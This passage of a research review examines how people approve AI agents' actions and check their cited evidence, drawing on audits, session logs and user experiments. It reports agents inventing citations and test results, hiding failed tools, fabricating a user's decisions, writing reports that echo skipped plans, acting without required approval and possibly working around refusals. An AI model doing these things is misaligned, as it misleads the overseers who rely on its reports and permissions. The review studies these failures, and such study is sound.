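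They applied this to 20 research tasks and three open-source systems. Cited sources supported 59% of the claims that needed a citation in reports by Nvidia's AI-Q, 29% in those by MS-Agent and 7% in those by TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator introduced 85%, 53% and 100% of the errors respectively. The kind of error differed sharply between systems:

- In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in final reports were inventions, and the rest were citation faults.
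- In MS-Agent, about 11% were inventions. Some of its citations pointed to the system's own internal notes, which a reader can't open.
- In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% were inventions. Typically the orchestrator attached a precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

A language model also did the judging here, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The exact percentages should be given little weight because there were only 20 tasks, but judging errors of that size are too small to explain the difference between 11% and 95%.

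### Evidence left out

Selective evidence is harder to audit because the auditor has to know what the agent could have included. An auditor can compare a summary with all the sources it cites to see which ones it used. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 11,000 real search queries and made this comparison for a sample of 1,100 queries per system. They split each summary into single facts and each source into blocks of about 100 words, and a language model estimated the likelihood that each block implied each fact. A source had contributed little to the summary if its best-matching blocks implied few of the facts, wherever it appeared in the list of citations.

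Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, used some cited sources less than others. Sources with a negative tone scored 13.8 percentage points below the average for their query, and forums and social media 22.1 points below. For GPT-4o-mini with web search, the gap for negative sources was 3.7 points and not statistically significant. Short documents also scored far lower in both systems. However, long documents have more chances to contain a match, and most of the gap disappears when the score uses a source's average block of text instead of its best match.

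In the payment case, the most important document in the mailbox is a supplier's warning about an impersonator. Its tone is negative, and Google's summaries underused sources with that tone. The parallel is loose because the queries were everyday factual questions from a collection dating to about 2018. Huang and colleagues also note that their measure can't show whether a neglected source deserved more attention.

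They also found less tentative language in answers that used search. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's answers without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% of Google's summaries. They suggest that the summaries sound surer than their sources warrant. The figures don't show that, because they compare the summaries with answers written without search, not with the sources. Less hedging may be justified after a search.

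Audits can also compare the pages a system read with the pages it cited. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* uses logs of about 14,000 real conversations and finds that Perplexity's Sonar visits about ten relevant pages per query but cites only three or four. The uncited pages may harmlessly repeat the cited ones or may contradict them, and a page count doesn't show which. Still, an approver who knew that the agent had left out six relevant pages would know to start by checking those.

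Audits can also use questions about disputed issues. DeepTRACE took 168 of its questions from ProCon, a website that sets out the arguments on both sides. Each question is worded to favor one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided if it contained no statement supporting one of the two sides. GPT-5's deep research agent gave one-sided answers to 55% of these questions, Copilot's Think Deeper mode to 95%, and You.com's research agent to none. Much of this looks like agreement with the premise of the question. Instructions to agents can have premises too. For example, an instruction to pay the invoices due this week assumes that the company owes the money.

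Agents can also report their own work selectively. Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 each reported only their best run, and a reader of the paper would need a record of the other runs to notice this.

### Evidence out of date

In the audit by Rao and colleagues, dead addresses that have an archived copy are a rough measure of one kind of staleness. They made up 6.6% of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent, 5.2% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.8% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems search a partly outdated index. However, they tested addresses from answers that others had collected earlier, so some of the pages may instead have disappeared after the system wrote its answer. The measure also excludes outdated documents that still open, such as an expired contract.

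*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of agents acting on outdated information. Its benchmark, published in October, has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. Each case lists the facts an agent must establish about the right item, in its current state, before changing anything. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for instance, the agent must confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate and is still eligible for a refund. Reading the same amount off a different charge doesn't count. A fixed program, not a language model, replays the tool calls and checks what the agent had established when it acted.

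Agents did far better at judging a described action than at gathering the evidence themselves. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, correctly chose to allow, block or defer in 97.7% of the 86 cases that asked only for a decision. In the 131 cases that required it to investigate and then take one action, it met every requirement 60.3% of the time. Across all ten combinations of model and software, success on those single-action cases ranged from 31% to 61%. Agents stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence. Once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly.

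That pattern makes approval difficult because the payment call on the screen can have the right payee and amount even though the agent never confirmed that the invoice was still unpaid. But these failures also include missing evidence and abandoned tasks, so 40% is not a rate of stale evidence. Lin and colleagues mention another 2026 benchmark, EnvTrustBench, which tests whether agents trust stale or manipulated observations too readily. The agents in Lin and colleagues' own study act without waiting for a person, so the results don't cover facts that change while an approval prompt is waiting for an answer.

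### Why the evidence goes wrong

Agents sometimes answer without retrieving a source. In the logs behind *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, 34% of Google Gemini's responses and 24% of GPT-4o's came without the model explicitly fetching any online content. Among the dead addresses that Rao and colleagues found, none of those from four OpenAI models with web search had an archived copy, which is consistent with the models composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 65% of the dead addresses had an archived copy, so most of them had once been real pages. However, each of the four models supplied only 296 to 402 addresses, and Rao and colleagues could not see how any of the systems retrieves pages.

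Systems also make errors when they have the right page but lose details while condensing it. In MS-Agent, the component that summarizes one page at a time runs on GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the system, and Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in only 0.9% of its sampled sentences. The component that writes whole chapters runs on the larger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 61.6%. In AI-Q, excerpts from a single page were faulty 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for summaries of all the pages from one search. Combining sources seems to cause many of these errors, which would also explain why support fell as Onweller and colleagues allowed more searches.

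Hirsch and colleagues tested this by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. Over 50 tasks, the share of claims that the cited sources supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true gain may be smaller. They also think the model's capability matters, because TrajectoryKit's small model invented claims at every stage, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models.

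A third explanation is that training rewards answers that look successful. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers train models to give fluent, complete and helpful answers, and put less weight on whether the model can verify what it writes. A tool failure appears to the model as one more line of text, and the model faces no penalty for carrying on as if the tool had worked. This fits the finding that agents hide more failures when they have to fill in a fixed format. It would mean that an agent can produce a false report without intending to deceive the approver. But Guo and colleagues varied the instructions and not the training, so their experiments don't test this explanation directly.

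OpenAI took specific steps to reduce deception in GPT-5, so the model's results partly test whether such steps work. When the document to download did not exist, GPT-5 never hid this, and it labeled any substitute file it wrote as synthetic. But when it only lacked a download tool, it failed to report this in 72.5% of the tasks, slightly above the average for the 11 models.

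## Records of agents in use

Researchers chose the tasks in those audits, and nobody had to approve the results. Records of agents in everyday use can show what approvers see and how they respond. Most of these records come from programmers, because coding agents log their work in detail. As a result, they cover shell commands and finished code far more often than payments.

### What approval prompts show

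As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues surveyed could pause for approval. Working mainly from public documentation, they compared how much information each product gave the approver. The least detailed prompts, which ChatGPT's Actions and the general-purpose agent Manus used by default, request permission without giving any context. The most common kind shows the raw command on a single line, and a few products add an explanation of the risk. Some prompts preview a change or outline a plan, but these are mostly for file edits and whole plans, while most requests are for single commands.

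None of the designs Wang and colleagues describe attaches sources or test results to the approval request. A coding agent usually gives the approver its evidence through comments and reports in the surrounding conversation. The finance manager's prompt, which gives three reasons, is therefore more informative than most real prompts.

Even a programmer can find a raw command hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex asked to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the file for the old and new words. It also offered never to ask again about the editing command. A short command can give the approver even less to check, since approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever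 code is in that file, none of which appears in the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, posted between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, typically by turning off approval prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. At least six reports involved both problems. Better evidence in the prompt might have helped in the 31, but it could have done little for users who had turned prompts off.

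These numbers don't measure how often approval fails. People post about disasters but not about the thousands of prompts that caused no trouble, and harm that nobody notices rarely becomes a public report. Most of the reported incidents also had several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 incidents, and weaknesses in the software around it contributed to 218.

The reports also describe how agents reacted after doing damage. In cases where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, apologized in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, once by generating fake test results. An approver who then relied on the agent's next justification would be misinformed about the state of the files.

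Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, lists Article 14 among the duties that the Commission proposed to postpone. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has since adopted the postponement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Paying suppliers is not on the Annex III list. An approver can also be aware of automation bias and still not know what a one-line command will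 do.

### Reports that claim too much

If the evidence is in the agent's own commentary, the accuracy of that commentary in real sessions matters as much as the wording of the prompt. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a study of 8,600 coding sessions. Some came from Transluce's own use of agents and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of sessions by developers who opted in to logging. The logs contain the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

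Transluce looked for what it calls overselling, in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supports. The agent need not intend to deceive, but it must have been able to report accurately with little effort, for instance because it had just seen a test fail. The definition covers agents that present something unchecked as confirmed, leave out errors, or report work they never did.

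A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against written instructions. It listed the agent's claims about the state of the work, searched the session for evidence on each one, and dropped any claim if the agent had disclosed the specific gap. Telling the user to report any problems did not count as disclosing that nobody had run the tests. A false claim still counted if the agent corrected it three messages later, because the user could have acted on it in between.

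Transluce treated one borderline case as overselling, but not as severe. A user complained that a link was missing from a website's menu. The agent fixed the problem and successfully tested several functions, but when it requested the page itself, the site redirected it to a login screen. It then listed the link under "Verified working," although it had never seen the menu. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check by glancing at the screen.

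The judge rated a case severe if the agent's conduct was blatant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going into live use. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then wrote the strongest argument against each severe finding and decided whether to overturn it. Transluce's researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Its conclusion applies this figure to all 8,600 sessions, or about 155 severe cases, though its opening summary could be read as covering only the sessions from SWE-chat. At that rate, a developer who ran ten sessions a week would encounter a severe case about every five or six weeks.

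The true rate is more likely to be above the reported rate than below it. The second model could remove mistaken findings but could not add cases the first had missed, and the first had to treat anything unclear from the log as not severe. A Claude model also judged sessions that came mostly from Claude Code, and model judges can favor output from their own model family. A second judge from another company would not correct for this bias if it was not given the sessions the first had cleared.

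In one severe case, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to interview them and record their answers, which other agents would then treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty reply sixteen times. Each time, the agent attributed a choice to the user in its reasoning. It wrote these choices into a file, committed the file to the project and presented a summary of a dozen product decisions. The user replied that they were confused because they had not been asked any questions. The agent admitted that it had made up all the decisions.

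Guo and colleagues deliberately provoked similar behavior by giving agents tools that failed, but here it happened in ordinary work. This user could spot the invented choices without checking anything, because they knew they had not made them. A colleague who opened the file a week later would have seen what looked like a normal record of decisions, and would have needed the log to see that all sixteen replies were empty.

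### Reports that leave things out

Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements. One failed test in the log refutes "all tests pass," but to show that an agent left out something important, a judge has to read the whole session, work out what the agent knew or should have done, and confirm that the agent never mentioned it. Larger models could sometimes do this. Transluce chose not to measure related behavior such as laziness, because it could rarely prove that an agent had neglected a step. Its 1.8% figure therefore probably measures fabricated evidence better than selective evidence.

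It is easier to measure how much agents leave out of their reports than how much the omissions matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logged actions in 5,851 SWE-chat sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. They also asked a model to reconstruct the sequence of actions from the report alone. It recovered roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action, such as reading or editing.

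Most of those omissions are presumably harmless, since a summary needn't list every file the agent opened. But the share was about the same whether or not the user later had to correct the agent's work, so an approver can't treat a sparse report as a warning sign. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. In the payment case, an agent might say at the start that it will check the delivery note, skip that step, and then write its justification as if it had done the check.

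Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, but drew no conclusion because their model judge failed its test. Of 99 sampled claims, the model judged 66 to be supported by the log, and a human coder disputed 37 of those 66. Transluce used a stronger model with much more detailed instructions, so its judge may not share this fault. If it does, Transluce's figure is again too low.

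Researchers can use users' complaints to count false reports without asking a model to decide what is true. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A model flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded almost half, often because the developer had not expressed dissatisfaction. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of the 200 genuine.

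In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. That is about 3,640 episodes, or 18 for every 100 sessions, though one session can contain several. This rate is ten times Transluce's 1.8%, mainly because Tang and colleagues counted both minor and severe misreports. But they could count only misreports that a developer noticed and objected to, while Transluce's judge could also find false claims that the user had accepted.

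Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints over time, while the overall rate of complaints fell. The growing share doesn't necessarily mean that agents misreport more often, since developers may simply have had fewer other complaints as the agents' code improved.

These records can't be used to rank the models. In Transluce's data, each model worked on a different, nonrandom set of sessions. Developers may give a new model their hardest tasks, where there are more failures to conceal, or a particular user's instructions may make false claims easier to detect. A fair comparison would have to give every model the same tasks. Tang and colleagues did not attempt one, because many of their logs don't identify the model, and Claude models produced about 95% of the responses in the logs that do.

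### Two readings of a 97% approval rate

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it takes such a high rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation because it published the figure to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

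A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review and with none at all. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that approvers refuse 30. Careful approvers might refuse all 20 unsafe requests and 10 others that they didn't want. Approvers who refused 30 at random would stop fewer than one of the 20 on average. Both groups approve 97% of requests, but they differ in their unsafe approval rate, the share of unsafe requests that they let through. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing which requests were unsafe. Researchers can know this if they plant a dangerous command themselves, as Anthropic did in a separate study of 1,053 paid testers.

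Other records give some support to the idea that even a careful approver would have reason to refuse very few of the requests in Claude Code's prompts. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of the tool calls in their sessions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The requests in Claude Code's prompts may differ, though, because many tool calls never trigger a prompt, and risky commands may be more common among those that do. A command can also do serious harm without matching the pattern, for instance by sending a password to a stranger.

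In support of the other reading, Anthropic points to how many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules cover Python or a similar interpreter, which can run almost anything. Counting those who have bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands gives 62% of users. Some of them may work in isolated test environments where a mistake would do little harm, so switching prompts off isn't always careless.

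These habits also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts users still receive. If users exempt their most routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, and approving 97% of them looks more worrying. But users who exempt nothing receive the most prompts, so they affect the average most, and many of their prompts will be routine.

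Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this difference as evidence that people look more closely at requests other than permission prompts. The difference does show that users are willing to say no to an agent. A plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when changing course takes little effort.

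But a developer can reject a plan without checking any evidence. They might read a sound plan and decide to keep the old database after all, or realize that their original request left something out. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes they studied, and in 44% of those cases the developer's instructions had omitted something significant. Reading a plan can reveal such omissions. Plans also probably deserve rejection more often than single commands, since a plan makes many choices at once. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore can't measure a difference in attention.

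Anthropic also has some evidence that harmful actions get past manual approval. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, the agent took a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. The share among all sessions must be much lower, because this sample included only flagged ones. The figure also does not show that somebody clicked "approve" on each harmful action, since an earlier rule may have allowed it.

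### What approvers do outside the log

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described clicking through requests when "in a rush to deliver something."

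These answers probably make the respondents look more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The researchers also recruited volunteers through contacts and online communities, and people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part. Even so, about one in five admitted to approving by default, so inattention must account for some of the approvals in the logs.

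Reading a request carefully is also different from checking the evidence behind it. When asked what they look at, 31.8% said they check which file the request names and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. These details help show what the agent will do, but not whether its reasons are true. Practitioners do more checking after the agent has done the work. Of all 115 respondents, 73.9% said they review the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they look at its reasoning, logs or sequence of steps. A later check may be good enough for a code change that the developer can still undo, but it comes too late for a payment.

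A log would show almost nothing about how an approver checked the evidence. When a manager approves a payment, the entry is the same whether the manager phoned the supplier first or clicked without looking. Rejections can also be missing from the record. Tang and colleagues point out that developers sometimes discard an agent's work silently or fix the code themselves, and neither response leaves a complaint in the conversation.

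Even a recorded decision can be ambiguous. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, the agent stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Sometimes no person makes the decision. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" for email, but it created a draft without asking. A technical record in the browser, which an ordinary user would never open, marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, the chatbot said it had inferred permission from their request.

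Logs are most useful for finding contradictions within a session. If an agent reports that the tests passed and the log contains no test run, that claim is false or at least unsupported. But a log can't reveal an error in the sources themselves, such as a false match from the account check.

Approval software could also record how long a prompt stayed on the screen and whether anyone opened the attached contract. Opening the contract doesn't prove that the approver read its payment clause, but an approver who never opened it and had no other copy can't have checked its terms.

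## Whether people open the sources an AI cites

Someone reading a chatbot's answer with linked sources is in much the same position as a finance manager given a link to a contract. Both can rely on the claim as it stands or open the source to check it. Researchers have measured what readers of AI answers do.

The manager can check a claim by opening the contract, comparing its payment clause with what the agent wrote, or searching the mailbox for documents the agent never mentioned. Only the search can reveal whether the agent left out relevant documents.

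Most of the studies record only clicks or mouse movements. A click doesn't prove that anyone read the page, and a reader who already knows the answer may see no need to click. For example, a manager who negotiated the timber contract would know its payment terms. The click rate can therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of checking.

### Search pages with AI summaries

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center recorded a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes their 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary, and users clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

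That 1% may be slightly too low, because it covers only the first three cited sources and only the page the user visited next. Chapekis and colleagues also collected the search pages again in April, so some summaries may have differed from what the user saw. Even with both problems, the true figure is probably not much higher.

Users also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared. The difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for each query's length and form and for each person's habits. Browsing records alone can't establish the cause, because Google may show summaries for questions that need little reading.

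Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the cause with an experiment in January and February 2026. They randomly assigned some US users a browser extension that removed the summaries. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. The table compares 374 users whose summaries were removed with 396 who saw Google as usual, counting only searches that triggered a summary.

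| Measure | With a summary | Without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits that led to a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Chapekis and colleagues: visits after which the user stopped browsing | 26% | 16% |
| Agarwal and Sen: clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Agarwal and Sen: searches with no click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |

On searches that did not trigger a summary, the two groups in the experiment clicked about equally often, so the summaries seem to have caused the drop in clicks. Users without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. In a later article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen gave the drop as 39.8%, slightly more than the 38% in their paper.

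Users who saw no summary clicked more because they had to open a page to get the answer, not because they were checking something an AI had written. A summary made opening the page unnecessary, and an approval prompt can do the same for a source document. Without an agent, a manager has to open the contract to learn when payment is due, and may then notice the clause about accepting the goods. A manager who reads "payment due on delivery" in a prompt no longer has that reason to open the contract.

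### Links in chatbot answers

Many Google searches are too trivial for people to check the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave people more reason to look at them by asking 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of each answer they got from nine AI systems. The students asked questions such as why leaves change color in the fall. The instructions didn't mention references.

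The students still rarely used the references. Rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering over references with the mouse and 12% for clicking them. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate. The sample is very small, the systems date from July 2025, and some students presumably already knew why leaves change color, so they had less reason to check the references.

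Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found a similarly low rate in a larger group. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some saw answers with one or five numbered citations, which showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. Ding and colleagues counted passing the mouse over a citation as a check, even if the person didn't open the page. By this measure, participants checked 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%, and 83 of 197 people checked at least once. People who saw five citations were more likely to check than people who saw one, but a mouse is also more likely to cross one of five numbers by accident.

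Citations raised people's trust somewhat even when they were not opened. On average, participants rated their trust at 7.7 out of 10 for answers with no citations, 8.1 for answers with one and 8.2 for answers with five. Some participants saw random citations, which were web addresses taken from other people's questions and unrelated to the answer. Ding and colleagues report that even these raised trust, but the gain in their regression was only about 0.13 points, which is probably too small to distinguish from chance. More tellingly, people who had hovered over a random citation did not trust the chatbot any less on later questions.

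Even people who spend more time on an answer may not notice bad links. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, participants spent longer on the first answer and clicked more on its page if it came with references, but their trust did not differ significantly between answers with and without invalid links. The clicks could have been anywhere on the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants opened the invalid links.

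### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) come closer to measuring independent search in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which contained working links and was wrong half the time. A button next to the chatbot opened a Google search, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

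Most participants either checked every answer or checked none. Of the participants, 82 visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for some. In answer to a written question afterwards, though, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have consulted another AI instead, which Yazan and colleagues counted separately.

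An average rate of checking would therefore be a poor guide to how often any one approver checks. If a company checks half its payments, one manager might be phoning every supplier while another phones none. People who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to look elsewhere, and one participant wrote "I kind of blindly trust it." However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so checking may have affected those ratings.

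Participants who checked rarely started from the chatbot's links, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. Even if people visited five non-AI pages per question, which is probably a high estimate, they would have opened the chatbot's links about 60 times across 1,194 answers. The search button made it easy to search for other sources, and an independent search can be a better check than following the chatbot's links.

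People were no more likely to visit outside pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief also led them to reject correct answers. If approvers behave the same way, they will scrutinize an unsafe payment with plausible evidence no more than a safe one.

Visiting more outside pages did not predict more correct answers either. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues picked the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results, so a participant who searched could easily find the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

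People probably check less often outside this experiment. Participants knew that software was recording the pages they visited, and they had a search button in front of them. Most people who quit the survey did so when they learned they had to install the extension.

### Stakes, accountability and expertise

Participants in that experiment earned an extra £0.10 for a correct answer, while the finance manager could lose $18,400. Higher stakes make a check worth more, and people respond to them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice less often when money depended on their answers. When advice was available, they also answered more accurately if money was at stake. These experiments measured reliance on advice, not whether anyone opened a source.

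Lawyers answer to a court for what they file. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), lawyers who can independently check an AI tool's citations have a duty to do so. If full verification is too burdensome, they may check what they can and accept the remaining risk, but they may not rely on the tool without any review.

Some people file court documents without even looking up the cases they cite, which is the easiest check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown every year despite sanctions. Anyone who had looked up the cited cases would have found the problem before filing. The count doesn't measure how often filers skip this check, since more people now draft with AI and some of the filers were representing themselves. It also excludes fabrications that nobody noticed.

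Opposing lawyers can miss faults in a citation even though they have every reason to look for them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which the opposing lawyers apparently learned of fabricated citations only when the court raised them. The court declined to award them sanctions because they had not alerted it. The paper also discusses whether a tool that confirms only that a case exists is an adequate safeguard.

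Evidence on doctors is mixed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the text. Although the drafts were usually right, the physicians were accountable for them and had to verify each one in full, so reviewing took as long as before. They also knew that researchers were studying their reviews, which may have made them check more carefully.

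In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit and colleagues (2026) had five physicians rate AI answers to dilemmas from their own practice. About 65% of the citations from OpenAI's o1 model did not exist, but this didn't lower the physicians' satisfaction. OpenEvidence, a medical system that invented no citations, did not get higher ratings. The physicians could not use the answers to treat patients, so they had less reason to check the citations than they would in practice. They may also have judged the advice by what they already knew.

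Primary care physicians interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* described several ways of checking AI output. They compared it with their own knowledge, followed their gut feeling, reread the text or asked the model further questions, and some also looked at the sources. Most of these checks wouldn't appear in a log of clicks. A physician can spot a wrong dose from personal knowledge, but a manager can't tell that way whether a supplier changed banks last week.

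Scientific peer reviewers more closely resemble people who approve AI agents' actions, because they judge work whose authors chose the evidence. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected that a reference was fake. The sample is small, but people have little reason to exaggerate their own neglect.

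The strongest example of professionals checking an agent's work comes from *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, by Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026). They watched ten biologists use Claude Science, an Anthropic tool that writes and runs analysis code, on their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work. Four opened their data in napari, an image viewer outside the agent, because the agent's fixed plots didn't let them compare a result with the cells. One needed 24 minutes to get a working view after the first attempt failed.

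These biologists had the original images, knew what the tissue should look like and wanted a correct result for their own research. A manager approving invoices for goods that someone else ordered has fewer of these advantages. Two researchers were also watching and had asked the biologists to think aloud, which probably encouraged checking. Hugie and colleagues planted no errors, so the study shows that the biologists looked, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they would have caught.

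### Volume and time pressure

Participants in the study by Ding and colleagues did not check less over ten questions, and those in the study by Yazan and colleagues did not visit fewer outside pages over six. Both tasks were far too short to show whether a manager with forty invoices a week would check less over time.

People who are short of time may trust an AI less without acting much on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI answer into claims and shows the evidence for each. Participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but many made few edits to their text in the time available. Learning the new interface may have used up some of that time.

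Workload also matters outside the laboratory. Hugie and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Lebovitz and others, of radiologists in three hospital departments that used AI. Radiologists in one department investigated the AI's recommendations and compared them with their own reading of the images. Those in the other two did not, and they left the AI's input out of their final decisions. Investigating took considerable effort, and the radiologists were already stretched by their daily work. An overworked radiologist can ignore the AI and still make a diagnosis, but a manager who ignores an approval prompt holds up the payment.

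People with several steps to review may also leave some of them to others. In a pilot for the biology study, one scientist closely inspected the agent's first outlines of cells, then moved on to get to the later stages, saying that others would examine the outlines more. A finance manager might likewise leave payments for an auditor to check, but the auditor could catch a wrong one only after the money had been sent.

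## Experiments in which people approve or review agents' work

Researchers who plant unsafe requests themselves can calculate the unsafe approval rate that records of real use can't show.

In some of their experiments, the problem was visible in the prompt and participants only had to notice it. In others, participants had to compare the agent's report with something else, such as a shopping cart, a web page or the result of their own test. The finance manager would have to make this second kind of check to catch most of the faults that could cost them money.

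### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

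Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, so the unsafe approval rate was 86.4%. Anthropic's automated check, a model that evaluates each tool call before it runs, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only the check stopped and how many only the tester stopped, and the other two numbers in the table can be calculated from those counts.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
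|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

As the programmer Simon Willison points out, the check still let 11% of the commands through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so having a person review the commands that passed the check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

An approval from one of these testers is also weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose they approve 97% of safe commands, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve prompts of all kinds. If 2% of commands are unsafe, then by Bayes' rule an approved command has a 1.8% chance of being unsafe. The finance manager's risk fell just as little when favorable evidence accompanied 90% of unsafe payments.

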